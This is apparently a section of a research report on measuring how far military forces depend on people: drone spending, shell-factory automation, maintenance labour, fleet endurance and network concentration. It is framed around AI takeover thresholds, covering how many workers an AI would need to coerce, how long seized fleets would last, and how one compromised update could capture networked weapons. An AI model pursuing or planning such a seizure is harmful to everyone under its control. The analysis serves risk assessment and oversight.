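The uncrewed share of strikes, meaning targets hit, is the best of these measures for the partial-control threshold, provided it covers only the forces in one place. Where there has been no fighting, an analyst has to estimate it from exercises or from the number of drones that available crews could launch in a day. Sorties are a worse measure because a flight that hits nothing counts as much as one that destroys a bridge. Sortie counts are more useful for surveillance drones, which don't strike anything.

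The share of strikes is also the natural starting point for the removal test, provided the analyst then excludes strikes that needed a pilot. If 5 per cent of the drone strikes in the example involved no human choice of target, those strikes would make up 1.7 per cent of all strikes, compared with 33 per cent for drone strikes as a whole.

The yearly change in the uncrewed share of new spending is more useful for tracking gradual disempowerment, because it changes early and governments publish it regularly. None of these measures suits the headcount threshold, for which counting the workers directly is much better. Value comes closest, since an $80 million aircraft takes far more labour to build and repair than a $2,000 drone.

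### Why uncrewed spending overstates autonomy

Buying drones may not reduce the number of people in a force, even though nobody is aboard the aircraft. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and its spending on uncrewed systems grew along with the number of people flying them. Tens of thousands more people could therefore refuse to attack, so the rise in spending would be misleading as a measure of Ukraine's ability to fight without people.

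In its Drone Dominance request, the Pentagon asked for $4.50 billion for collaborative autonomy (software) and $4.32 billion for force generation (preparing people), or $1.04 for software for every dollar for training. If later requests kept drone purchases steady but shifted money from training to software, that would suggest the Pentagon expected each operator to control more drones. The ratio is only a weak leading indicator, because the training money also covers exercises and commanders, and Congress has mostly declined to fund the request behind the 2026 figures.

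Counting only uncrewed spending can also miss automation. The same package includes $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure, nearly three times the amount for buying uncrewed systems, and $500 million for AI projects in areas that include intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. This spending could replace analysts, clerks and mechanics without buying any drones. Anyone tracking automation should therefore tag AI budget lines separately from drone spending and link them to the functions they might automate.

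### Records outside the United States

No other major military power publishes anything as complete as the American exhibits. China announces a total defence budget each March without a list of weapons programmes. Its armed forces and their suppliers have posted many procurement notices online, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have used them to study contracts for military AI. The notices are good evidence of what a unit wanted but much weaker evidence of what it received, and they don't include secret purchases.

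Russia publishes overall defence figures but keeps its long-term armament programme secret. Its officials announce drone production totals, which they have a strong incentive to inflate. Wreckage and the number of drones launched in attacks provide an independent check, although they miss drones held in reserve.

European records are better, but they differ by country. Germany's parliamentary budget committee has to approve procurement contracts worth more than €25 million, which creates a public record close to the contract stage. French budget documents list planned orders and deliveries of major equipment. The European Union's tender database covers many defence contracts, though governments can exempt sensitive ones. These countries don't share a common label for uncrewed systems, so an analyst has to tag each country's line items by hand.

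The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms has a common category for uncrewed combat aircraft. But reporting is voluntary and mostly concerns imports and exports, and the category was designed for large armed drones, so the register contains little information about the cheap drones that Russia and Ukraine make domestically by the million.

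## Measuring automation in munitions and weapons factories

Budget records show what a force has bought but not how many people made it. That number matters more the longer a war or occupation lasts, because weapons get used up and must be replaced. Analysts can borrow several measures from civilian industry, though they weren't designed to show what would happen if the workers left.

### Four measures

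| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | Hours worked ÷ units that pass inspection | Suppliers' work, and whether the line could run without the remaining hours |
| Output per worker | Units made, or their value, ÷ employees | Overtime and, if output is in dollars, some price changes |
| Robot density | Industrial robots ÷ employees × 10,000 | Machines that aren't robots, and whether the robots work |
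| Hands-off share | Steps that no person touches ÷ all steps | Repairs, setting up, and the time each step takes |

Labour hours per unit is the most useful of the four because it can be added up along a supply chain. It should count only units that pass inspection. ProPublica's *Fiasco in the Factory* (2026) reports that a General Dynamics plant in Mesquite, Texas, opened in 2024 with robots throughout and had produced no usable shells two years later, which means its labour hours per usable shell were infinite.

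Robot density, the number of robots per worker, is the least useful indicator. General Dynamics laid off or furloughed most of the workers at its Mesquite plant, which would have sharply raised the plant's robot density for as long as the robots remained. The measure also leaves out lathes, furnaces and conveyors, which do most of the work in an old shell plant.

### What the official statistics cover

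No government publishes a regular series on how automated its arms factories are. The closest American figures are for output per hour worked, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). It groups ammunition and ordnance under "other fabricated metal products" and missiles under "aerospace products and parts".

| Industry group | Employees in 2025 | Output per hour, 2024 to 2025 | Output per hour, yearly average since 2019 |
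|---|---|---|---|
| Other fabricated metal products | 290,700 | −6.1% | −3.7% |
| Aerospace products and parts | 575,600 | +3.7% | −2.2% |

Both groups are mostly civilian, so their figures do not show that arms factories are becoming less automated. Mewayz's *NAICS 332993*, an undated directory page and a weak source, lists 13,856 employees for makers of ammunition other than small-arms rounds. If that figure is roughly right, these makers account for about 5 per cent of their group, and even doubling their productivity would barely change the group's figure. The Bureau also warns that output per hour reflects many influences besides technology, including how fully factories use their capacity, and its output figures for the two latest years are estimates.

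The Census Bureau's economic census separates ammunition, ordnance and missiles, and it reports the hours of production workers. But it comes out only every five years, and it measures output mainly in dollars, so a rise in the price of explosives could look like a rise in output per worker.

The standard source on robots is the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. In 2024 there were 132 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, 307 in the United States, 166 in China and 1,220 in South Korea. The federation can calculate density for individual industries, but it gives no figure for weapons or ammunition. National figures are a poor substitute because South Korea's record density, for example, comes largely from its electronics and car industries.

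China's figure also depends heavily on the number of workers used as the denominator. A year earlier the federation had put China at 470, above Germany and Japan. The figure fell by almost two thirds after the federation adopted updated Chinese data on the number of workers, even though China was still installing more robots than the rest of the world combined.

The remaining sources are audits and reports on individual plants. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) examined how well the Pentagon had expanded production of its standard shell. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, quotes its main finding that output had risen from 14,000 to 36,000 rounds a month by March 2026, against a goal of 100,000.

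*New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production* (Urbaniak, 2025), an Army article, reported that monthly shell output had "nearly quadrupled" since 2022 and would have to double to reach 100,000. That implies about 50,000 shells a month, seven months before the inspectors' figure of 36,000. The Army may have been counting capacity rather than shells produced. Dividing the same workforce's hours by 50,000 instead of 36,000 would give a figure for labour hours per shell that is 28 per cent too low.

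### From steel bar to packed shell

The 155 mm shell is a good product to follow because the Army has shown reporters around the plants. One factory makes the metal body and another fills it with explosive. The old body plant is in former locomotive workshops in Scranton, Pennsylvania, and the old filling plant, in Iowa, uses a line that dates from the Second World War. The new plants are in Mesquite, for bodies, and Camden, Arkansas, for filling. A dash in the table means no detail is public.

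| Step | Scranton and Iowa | Mesquite and Camden |
|---|---|---|
| Cut steel bars into blocks | Saws with operators | – |
| Heat the blocks and forge them into tubes | Robot moves the hot steel | Robots move the hot steel |
| Measure the hot tubes | Worker | – |
| Cool the tubes | Conveyor | – |
| Machine the body and shape the nose | Lathes and presses, some staffed | Robots and a new type of rolling machine |
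| Heat-treat the body | Furnace on a conveyor line | – |
| Weld on a copper band | Worker prepares the shell, machine welds | – |
| Paint | Automatic spray guns | – |
| Fill with explosive | Robots, with operators moving materials | Machines with very few operators |
| Check and pack | People review X-rays | Machines with very few operators |

The first column combines several accounts. Stars and Stripes (2023) describes how the steel is processed in Scranton, where a heat-shielded robot works all day at 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Reporters from the local television station WNEP watched a worker measure each tube inside and out before returning it to the conveyor. The details about the copper band and the X-rays come from Wheaton's *People and progress* (2025).

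At the old plants, people seem to play no part in four of the ten steps (forging, cooling, heat treatment and painting), and machines do most or all of the work in eight. The automated share is therefore 40 per cent if only the steps without people count, and 80 per cent if steps done mostly by machine count too, even though the buildings are a century old and the plants would not normally be called automated.

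Some labour falls between the steps, so reducing it would not change the hands-off share. For example, when Scranton switches a press to another kind of shell, workers have to change its dies. Lopez (2019), in *Scranton AAP Manufactures Projectiles to Enhance Munitions Readiness*, reports that new equipment cut this work from 18–24 hours of labour to 2–4.

Labour hours per shell can only be estimated. Scranton had about 300 workers and made more than 11,000 of these shells a month in 2023. Assuming each worker put in 160 hours a month, a shell body took about 4.4 hours. This estimate is somewhat too high, because the plant also makes mortar and naval shells. *General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems*, in the trade publication Defense and Munitions, lists plans for 185 jobs and 50,000 shells a month at Camden, or about 0.6 hours for each shell filled. But the whole country was making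 only 36,000 a month in March 2026, so if Camden had hired all its staff by then, it was taking more than 0.8 hours per shell.

The gap between 4.4 and 0.6 does not measure the difference between old and new plants, because forging steel and pouring explosive are different jobs. A fair comparison would need staffing figures for Iowa's old filling line or for a working Mesquite plant.

### Why Mesquite failed

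Former workers told ProPublica that oil-soaked robot arms at Mesquite caught fire while moving steel heated to 1,800 degrees. The arms dropped blocks and smashed into other machines. Automated carts got lost, and workers took turns hitting the presses with sledgehammers to keep them going. General Dynamics says the article "fundamentally mischaracterizes" what happened, but the Army accepted the inspectors' finding that the plant had made no acceptable parts.

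This is fairly weak evidence that heavy industry resists automation. The production line came from a Turkish company, Repkon, which had designed it for an older shell made of a different steel. The Army bought three of these lines without first seeing one make the newer shell. The robot in Scranton does much the same forging job without trouble. In Camden, an Army contracting officer who toured the filling plant said that "all of the processes were automated".

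The Mesquite factory shows that announcements can overstate automation. At the opening ceremony, the shells on display came from other plants, and one seemed to be plastic. Two months later, the chief executive of General Dynamics told investors that the first line was "running and producing as we anticipated". Anyone who added the factory to a dataset on its opening day would have credited the Army with making 30,000 shells a month on highly automated lines. The company is now replacing most of the Turkish equipment with traditional machines like Scranton's, and it has hired a three-year-old firm to add AI.

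Repkon kept the passwords for important equipment, and American workers sometimes saw a machine start moving because somebody in Turkey was operating it. The workers tore out the hardware that allowed remote access. The Army says it has no evidence of sabotage or spying. An AI that had taken control of a factory's software could run the machines remotely too, and people on the floor with tools could stop it. A survey of automated factories should therefore record who can operate the machines from outside and whether anybody on site can cut the connection.

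### A line that is 80 per cent automated

In a hypothetical example, a filling plant runs 480 hours a month at 100 shells an hour, making 48,000 shells. Each employee works 160 hours a month, so the plant needs three shifts.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per shell | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Employees | 300 | 60 |
| Employees on each shift | 100 | 20 |
| Shells per employee per month | 160 | 800 |
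| Output if everybody leaves for a month | About zero | About zero |

The usual formula for the share of labour automated is 1 minus the ratio of new hours to old, which gives 1 − 0.2/1.0, or 80 per cent. But suppose a shell jams every 20 minutes on average and somebody has to free it. If all 60 employees left, the plant would fill about 33 more shells and stop. On the removal test, it would still lose nearly all its output, as it would have with 300 workers. Lee's argument about the last one per cent therefore applies to a single plant.

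An AI or a general who wanted shells would now need to persuade, pay or frighten 20 people on a shift instead of 100. The remaining workers may be harder to replace, though. The 60 who stayed are electricians and explosives technicians, while the 240 who left may have mostly lifted shells onto conveyors, a job newcomers could have learned in weeks. Sixty people can also agree on a strike more easily than 300 can. On balance, the 80 per cent fall in staff probably weakens the human check, but by a smaller proportion.

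The missing measure is how long the line runs before it needs a person. If jams come at random, the chance of running t hours without one is e^(−t/m), where m is the average time between jams. With m at 20 minutes, the line has almost no chance of running unattended through an eight-hour night shift. For a 90 per cent chance, m would have to reach about 76 hours, or 228 times its present value. Labour per shell could stay close to 0.2 hours through most of that improvement, because managers would keep technicians on hand until they trusted the machines. Factories usually log their stoppages, but the data is rarely public.

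No American ammunition plant seems to be near that point. Wheaton describes a line in Iowa for 40 mm rounds as fully automated but says it relies on human oversight. In the same article, Brigadier General Dan Duncan, who commands the Army's ammunition plants, says they will always need an "artisan workforce" because machines lack the feel for some tasks. His "always" deserves some scepticism because he has thousands of employees to reassure, but he is well placed to know what the machines can't do at present.

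The Army is still trying to remove the handling work. In July 2026 it broke ground on a replacement for Iowa's old line. Chambers (2026) describes the new line as combining advanced automation with "tried and tested processes" (*Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa*). The contractor's head told Axios that he wanted to drastically reduce the material handling that operators do today (*Army kickstarts plans for huge artillery ammo factory in Iowa*, 2025).

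### Following the parts upstream

A filling plant with no workers would still need shell bodies and explosive. Inspectors called the metal bodies "the limiting factor", according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026). The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but without Mesquite it would have bodies for only 71,000. General Dynamics hopes to add 20,000 from Mesquite next year, which would still leave more than a third of the filling capacity idle. Automating Camden further would therefore produce no more shells. (How to combine such weak links into one estimate is a later step.)

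The supply of explosives is also vulnerable. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and has relied on imports since. The Army has given a $435 million contract for a new TNT plant to an American company that Repkon's chief executive co-founded, though the company says it is wholly separate from Repkon.

The total labour in a weapon is the hours spent assembling it plus the hours spent making its parts and the parts of those parts. The LUCAS, a one-way attack drone developed by SpektreWorks and modelled on Iran's Shahed, costs about $35,000. Suppose that assembling one takes 40 hours, that the bought-in parts cost $25,000, and that every $125 of parts takes an hour of labour somewhere in the supply chain. The parts would then account for 200 hours of labour and the whole drone for 240. Replacing every assembly worker with a robot would remove only 17 per cent of the labour.

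SkyFoundry, an Army plan made public in 2025, takes the opposite approach. The Army wants to mass-produce small drones in its own arsenals and depots, and officials spoke of reaching 10,000 a month. They also wanted an American supply of motors, batteries and circuit boards, many of which come from China. If the plan works, SkyFoundry will employ far more people per drone than a small firm that assembles purchased parts, and it will look less automated on every measure in the first table. Yet it might depend on fewer people in total once the small firm's suppliers are counted, because SkyFoundry's own workers would do jobs that those suppliers do. Comparisons between drone makers are only fair if they cover the same stages of the supply chain.

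Economists trace the labour used to make a factory's purchased inputs with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The American tables include a row for ammunition and arms only in the most detailed edition, which is published about every five years and several years late. The tables are also built on the assumption that imports take as much labour as the same goods made domestically.

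That assumption is weakest for Chinese parts, which are also the most important ones for drones. Steckler concludes that mass-producing autonomous drones would require alternatives to Chinese components, and that these alternatives do not yet exist. In a small-scale example of a cut-off, China imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024, and the company rationed its customers to one battery per drone. Embargoes can be evaded, however. Russia gets the Nvidia processors in its drones from grey-market suppliers.

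Dependence on Chinese parts would be a serious obstacle for an AI that had seized only American forces, since the Chinese government and workers could withhold them. An analyst can measure this dependence in days of stock, meaning how long a factory could keep producing if deliveries stopped. It would matter little to an AI with control in both countries. Making each Chinese part may also take fewer people than it used to, as China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

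### General-purpose robots

Most factory robots repeat one movement in one place, and people do the odd jobs in between, such as moving parts and clearing jams. A robot that could do those jobs could replace the last 20 workers on the shift, while adding more welding arms would not.

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling robots in a post titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96 per cent success, which is impressive for a general-purpose machine. The Iowa contractor wants to automate this kind of handling.

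The robot isn't yet good enough to work alone. If it made one attempt every 30 seconds (an assumption), a 4 per cent failure rate would mean about five failures an hour. If a shell needed 20 such moves and failures were independent, only 44 per cent of shells would be finished without a failure. Many failures would be harmless if the robot noticed and tried again, so a more useful measure is how often a person had to step in. Dropping a shell full of TNT would also be more dangerous than dropping a car part.

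The company that makes the software ran the trial as a proof of concept, and one success rate can't show how fast the technology is improving. Measuring human interventions per hour every year, on the same handling task in a working factory, could show that. An ammunition plant could begin with empty shells.

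## Measuring how much human maintenance a force needs

A force cut off from its factories can keep fighting only while its existing weapons still work. Setting a takeover threshold requires an estimate of how long a force would keep working if human maintenance stopped. Analysts have to derive this estimate, because governments publish a fair amount about how much labour maintenance takes but much less about how long a force would last without it.

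### Repair hours and headcounts

Most of the useful figures take one of these forms:

- Maintenance man-hours per flight hour: the hours people spend repairing and servicing an aircraft, divided by the hours it flies.
- Depot labour hours: the hours worked at depots, the industrial sites where people strip and rebuild aircraft, ships and engines.
- People per continuously flown drone: everyone needed to keep one drone over an area day and night, including relief shifts and crews for the spare aircraft.

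Data on repair hours come from mechanics, who log each job in a database. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2023) used to take its naval aircraft data from a system called DECKPLATE, but the Navy now also reports availability through a second system. Analysts should check which system a figure comes from before comparing years. Data on depot hours are scarcer. The Pentagon must tell Congress each year how it divides depot work between its own staff and contractors, but it reports the split in dollars rather than hours.

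| System | Measure | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 fighter, Air Force version | Man-hours per flight hour | 4.79 | About 2022 |
| F-35 fighter, Marine Corps version | Man-hours per flight hour | 7.48 | About 2022 |
| F-35 fighter, Navy version | Man-hours per flight hour | 7.55 | About 2022 |
| Twelve F-16 fighters | Military personnel, direct / total | 420 / 1,260 | 2021 |
| Twelve MQ-9 Reaper drones | Military personnel, direct / total | 380 / 1,020 | 2021 |
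| One continuous Predator or Reaper patrol | People | Nearly 200 | 2016 |
| One Arleigh Burke destroyer | Military personnel, direct / total | 350 / 710 | 2021 |

The F-35 figures come from Defense Daily's *U.S. F-35 Maintenance Man Hours Per Flight Hour Rate Improves Since 2018*, an undated article that doesn't specify whether they include depot work. Comparable repair hours for the Reaper and the destroyer are hard to find, so this section uses headcounts instead. The squadron and ship headcounts come from CBO's *The U.S. Military’s Force Structure* (2021) and cover every job, including flying. The totals add support units and a share of overhead such as recruiting, but leave out civilians and contractors. CBO has since released estimates for 2025 to 2029 with an online tool. The tool covers only units already in the budget documents, so new kinds of drone squadron will appear in it late.

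Taking the pilot out of the aircraft reduces staffing surprisingly little. Twelve Reapers need about 10 per cent fewer military personnel than twelve F-16s, or 19 per cent fewer when support and overhead are included. A graphic in The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015) lists 77 maintenance posts for a single patrol, compared with 14 pilots and 14 sensor operators. The patrol figure is from the U.S. Air Force's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*.

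Drones spend more time in the air than crewed aircraft, according to a CBO study described in Defense Daily's *Pentagon Drones Have Flown Twice the Flying Hours of Manned Aircraft*. The study compared three drones with six crewed aircraft on similar surveillance missions. The saving in human maintenance is therefore probably larger per hour flown than per aircraft, although the study did not compare drones with fighters.

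It helps to count maintainers separately from other personnel. According to *Apples and Oranges*, an old Air & Space Forces Magazine article, a patrol by the high-flying Global Hawk drone took about 260 people, about 160 of them imagery analysts. Software that replaced every analyst would cut the headcount by about 60 per cent without reducing the number of mechanics.

### Fewer repair hours can mean more broken aircraft

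The F-35 programme required no more than nine maintenance man-hours per flight hour, and all three versions came in well under that. But GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the share of time an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. Air Force officials blame part of the latest decline on new aircraft that arrived with unfinished software.

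Man-hours per flight hour can fall simply because the aircraft that need the most maintenance have stopped flying. Suppose ten jets each fly 20 hours a month. Eight of them need 80 hours of maintenance each that month and the other two need 180, so the fleet averages five man-hours per flight hour. If the two worst jets run out of spare parts and sit unrepaired in a hangar, the average falls to four. The fleet would appear 20 per cent less dependent on mechanics because a fifth of its aircraft were out of service.

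Something like this may have happened with the F-35, since a lack of parts has grounded many of the aircraft. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office for fiscal year 2024, found that the Air Force and Marine Corps versions had needed unplanned maintenance less often each year since 2019. Repairs on every version still took longer than the requirements allowed, and the better reliability had little apparent effect on how many aircraft could fly.

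A very small share of the parts can limit how many aircraft are able to fly. The main contractor's study, cited by GAO, found that suppliers could not make 48 parts, or 2 per cent of the total, fast enough. Some of these parts, such as the canopy, are among the main reasons aircraft are grounded.

Military mechanics also need the contractor's help to fix some corrosion because they lack the technical data. Any count of the people a force can't operate without should therefore include the contractor's specialists, though an AI that had stolen the data might need them much less.

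None of this suggests that newer crewed aircraft need people any less. CBO's *Availability, Use, and Operating and Support Costs of F-35 Fighter Aircraft* (2025) found that F-35s become less available as they age and are less available than other fighters of the same age. CBO's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military’s Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040* projects that American fighters will be available less and fly less between 2026 and 2040, even though the fleet will be younger on average than in 2025.

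### How long a fleet lasts without repair

A simple model turns reliability into endurance. Suppose a fleet starts with N₀ usable aircraft, each flying h hours a day, and that a fault serious enough to ground an aircraft occurs every m flight hours on average. Each day, a fraction of roughly h/m of the remaining aircraft drops out. If nobody repairs them, the expected number left after t days is:

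N(t) = N₀ × e^(−ht/m)

If 200 aircraft each fly two hours a day and have a grounding fault every 50 flight hours, about 4 per cent of those still usable drop out each day. After 30 days, about 60 remain usable (200 × e^(−1.2)). The table shows how much this result depends on m. All the table's inputs are assumptions.

| Flight hours between grounding faults (m) | Days until half the fleet is grounded | Aircraft left after 30 days |
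|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 50 | 17 | 60 |
| 200 | 69 | 148 |
| 500 | 173 | 177 |

The model assumes that all 200 aircraft work on the first day. If only 44 per cent did, as in the F-35 fleet, the 60 survivors would fall to about 27. It also assumes that faults occur independently and at a constant rate, that the enemy shoots nothing down, and that fuel, weapons and launch crews are still available. Wear would speed up the decline. But an AI with no pilots to protect might fly aircraft that a human commander would ground, which would slow the decline but cause more crashes.

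In effect, the model gives the fleet a fixed stock of flying time. On average, 200 aircraft with 50 hours each can fly 10,000 hours before the last one is grounded, however the owner spreads them out. Flying every aircraft two hours a day uses 7,000 hours in the first month. Keeping one aircraft in the air at all times uses 24 hours a day, so the stock would last about 417 days. Parked aircraft deteriorate too, and if each aircraft also had a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each day, that would fall to about 225 days.

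Endurance therefore depends on what the force is for. A fleet that would be useless after a month of major war might still be able to intimidate a capital for most of a year. An analyst should publish at least two endurance figures, one at a wartime rate of flying and one at the rate needed to police a population that can't shoot back.

The model also shows how few mechanics an AI might need to keep. If R aircraft return to service each day, the fleet settles at R × m/h aircraft. Eight repairs a day would sustain all 200 aircraft, and two would sustain 50. Assuming 30 hours of labour per repair, eight people working eight-hour days could keep 50 aircraft flying.

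That is a bare minimum, because it leaves out inspections, refuelling, loading weapons and making spare parts. The same 50 aircraft would need about 60 mechanics at the rate reported for the Air Force's F-35, or 1,750 military personnel, including pilots, at the F-16's staffing level. An AI might manage to recruit or coerce even 1,750 people, so the headcount threshold could depend more on the number of people who make the spares than on the number who fit them.

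The nearest public equivalent of m is the mean flight hours between critical failures, which DOT&E charts for each version of the F-35. This measure counts any equipment failure that would prevent one of the aircraft's missions, even if the aircraft could still fly others, so it understates endurance. Unreported software problems have the opposite effect. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the report for fiscal year 2025, notes that pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight and seldom report it, so the reliability figures miss these problems.

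The figures are also old. Government and contractor teams review the maintenance records before publication, so the 2024 report had reliability data only up to fiscal year 2023. The 2025 report refers readers to the 2024 one.

An exercise would give better evidence than any of these records. In 2023 and 2024, F-35 testers temporarily disconnected parts of the aircraft's logistics software to see how well the jets could keep flying without it. A similar test could withdraw the mechanics from a squadron of 12 aircraft for two weeks. Under the assumptions above, about seven should still be usable. Chance alone could easily move the result by two in either direction, so testers would need to repeat the exercise.

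### Drones that nobody repairs

A drone that explodes on its first flight needs almost no maintenance. If a force replaced its fighter aircraft with such drones, much of the labour would move from repair to production, even though the force would seem not to depend on mechanics any more.

For expendable weapons, the equivalent of the decay model is stock endurance, the number in store divided by the number used each day. Ukraine has reportedly used about 9,000 drones a day, or 3.3 million a year, which is consistent with the Ukrainian production that Steckler reports. At that rate, a stock of 100,000 would last 11 days. If we assume that a drone and its parts take ten hours of labour to make, replacing a day's use would take 11,250 people working eight-hour days, none of whom would appear in a measure of maintenance.

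If production continues, the stock shrinks each day only by the difference between use and output. Factories that could make 6,000 drones a day without people would make the stock last 33 days instead of 11. At 9,000 a day it would never run out, so analysts need to read stock endurance alongside the measures of factory labour.

The 11-day figure applies to a large war between two armies. Somebody holding a disarmed city might use 100 drones a day, so the same stock would last 1,000 days on paper, although many of the batteries would probably fail before then. Even for a large war, 11 days may be too short if some of the 9,000 drones return and can be reused.

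Stocks are harder to observe than aircraft. Armies rarely reveal how many drones they have in store, and an analyst who estimates the number by subtracting use from deliveries can make a large error. If deliveries were 1,000,000 and estimated use was 900,000, an error of up to 5 per cent either way in the estimate would mean the stock could be anywhere from 55,000 to 145,000 drones, or 6 to 16 days' supply.

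### Labour saved and labour removed

New maintenance technology can save labour, so that people do the same work in fewer hours, or remove it, so that the work continues for a stated period with nobody there. Companies mostly advertise savings, but removal matters far more for takeover risk, as it does in factories.

Uncrewed ships are some of the clearest cases of removal. Part of a destroyer crew's job is to keep the ship running, but an uncrewed ship has to operate without that upkeep until it returns to port. In 2021 Congress required the US Navy, before buying its planned large uncrewed ships, to show that their engines and generators could run for 720 hours (30 days) without any maintenance. Those tests take place on land, so they don't measure the effects of a month of salt water and heavy seas. Defiant, an experimental ship built for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, has no living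 quarters, and its designers want it to stay at sea for up to a year.

Designers get much of this endurance from spare equipment. If each of two engines has a 20 per cent chance of failing within a month and the ship can return to port on one, the chance of losing both is 4 per cent, provided the failures are independent. Bad fuel could stop both at once. The fleet still depends on human labour, because people in port have to refuel the ship and replace whatever broke. The useful indicator is the longest voyage a ship has completed without anybody boarding it, together with the hours of work it needed afterwards.

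Launching is more automated for small drones than for large ones. Reapers rely on local crews for take-off and landing, as The Guardian's graphic shows. Companies already sell docks from which a small camera drone can take off, land and recharge with nobody present, though someone has to come and fix the dock when it breaks. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine launched attack drones from trucks whose roofs opened by remote control, so nobody had to be beside them at launch. But people had loaded and armed every drone, and would have had to do so again for a second wave.

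Repair robots have mostly saved labour. Some strip paint from aircraft, and others crawl over ships' hulls looking for corrosion, but people still have to repair the damage that inspection robots find. The jobs that keep F-35s on the ground include patching the radar-absorbing coating and waiting for adhesives to set, and a robot would not make the adhesives set faster. The figure to track is R with no people present, the number of faulty aircraft that machines alone return to service each day. It appears to be zero for every combat aircraft in use.

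AI-predicted maintenance uses sensor readings and repair records to forecast when a part will fail, so that a mechanic can replace it beforehand. Militaries have been slow to put this into practice. The F-35 has a built-in system that monitors its condition, but programme officials told GAO that maintainers would wait until parts ran out before ordering more, when they could have used the available data to predict the best time to order. Wrong diagnoses can also create work, and DOT&E lists them among the reasons mechanics remove aircraft parts that turn out to be sound. At sea, the bottleneck is collecting data, and a Navy technology official quoted by Steckler said the service captures only "miniscule percentages" of what its warships produce.

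Better forecasts would do little for a fleet that had lost its mechanics. An AI could use them to choose the healthiest aircraft to fly, but worn parts would go unreplaced. Suppose that mechanics acting on good predictions raise the time between grounding faults from 50 flight hours to 100. An analyst who put 100 into the decay model would expect 110 of the 200 aircraft to be usable after a month without people. But the extra 50 hours came from the mechanics' work, so without them the time between faults would soon drop back towards 50 hours, and the number of usable aircraft after a month would be closer to 60. Estimates of m for a takeover scenario should therefore come from periods when nobody was replacing parts early.

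## Measuring how far weapons and command systems are networked

A fleet that could fly for months without mechanics would be of limited use to someone who had to take control of each aircraft separately. Suppose an army has 1,000 autonomous drones, and each drone's software has a 1 per cent chance each year of coming under hostile control (an invented figure). If the drones are separate, the army will lose about ten a year and almost never as many as 50. If all 1,000 take their orders or updates from one system with the same 1 per cent chance, the average loss is still ten a year, but the army loses all 1,000 together in about one year out of 100. Forethought's scenario of seizing deployed systems requires this kind of loss.

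Grading weapons one at a time can also miss autonomy that comes from the network. Just Security suggests that in future autonomy may lie mainly in a mesh of connected platforms rather than in individual weapons. A drone that can only follow orders would get the lowest grade, even if the orders came from software that chose the targets.

### Reach, authority and concentration

An analyst can describe a network with three measures:

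- Reach: the share of weapons that a common network can contact.
- Authority: what software on the network may do with those weapons. It may read their data, recommend an action to a person, or command them directly.
- Concentration: how far the force depends on the same supplier or the same AI model.

Analysts should measure reach separately for live links and software updates. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly fight without a radio link, so its reach through live links may be zero after launch. But if every V2U got its software from the same source, one bad update could still affect them all.

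Authority matters more than reach. The figures in this table are assumptions for a force of 10,000 weapons.

| Software's authority over firing | Weapons | Share of the force |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the weapon is not connected | 3,000 | 30% |
| Read | 4,000 | 40% |
| Recommend | 2,500 | 25% |
| Command | 500 | 5% |

The network reaches 70 per cent of the weapons, but its software can fire only 5 per cent of them without a person's agreement. If commanders let the software act on its own recommendations, that share would rise to 30 per cent, while the share the network reaches would stay at 70 per cent.

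The three grades of authority do not cover how orders are transmitted. Software that only recommends a strike may also carry the order once a person has approved it, and the receiving unit sees only the message. Analysts should therefore record whether units confirm important orders with a person through a separate channel.

For concentration, economists have a standard formula, the sum of squared shares:

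C = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first supplier's share of the force, s₂ the second's, and so on. The score is the chance that two weapons picked at random depend on the same supplier. A force split 60, 30 and 10 per cent among three suppliers scores 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. A force with four equal suppliers scores 0.25, and one with a single supplier scores 1. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce it, which is about 2.2 for a score of 0.46.

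The formula can obscure a dominant supplier when the other suppliers are small. One company with 49 per cent and 51 companies with 1 per cent each would score just under 0.25, about the same as four equal suppliers, but the largest company would supply almost twice as much of the force as any of those four. An indicator of takeover risk should therefore list the largest share in a separate column.

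Concentration can also differ between layers of the same system. Four drone makers with equal shares score 0.25, but if all four use one company's AI model, the score for models is 1. An analyst should calculate a separate score for each layer and worry most about the highest.

### The joint command effort

Since 2019 the Pentagon has been trying to connect its land, sea, air, space and cyber forces under the name Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Its early slogan was "every sensor-to-every shooter", which would have meant a reach close to 100 per cent. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) cites a senior Air Force official who said that people now largely regard the idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

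GAO auditors found analysts still reading data off several displays and typing it into another system. Eight of the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations, had their own large data-sharing projects, as did the Army, Navy and Air Force. In 2023 the Pentagon's digital and AI office had begun work on a layer to connect these sources, but it changed course under new leadership, and officials told GAO that there would be no single data repository or integration layer for the whole department.

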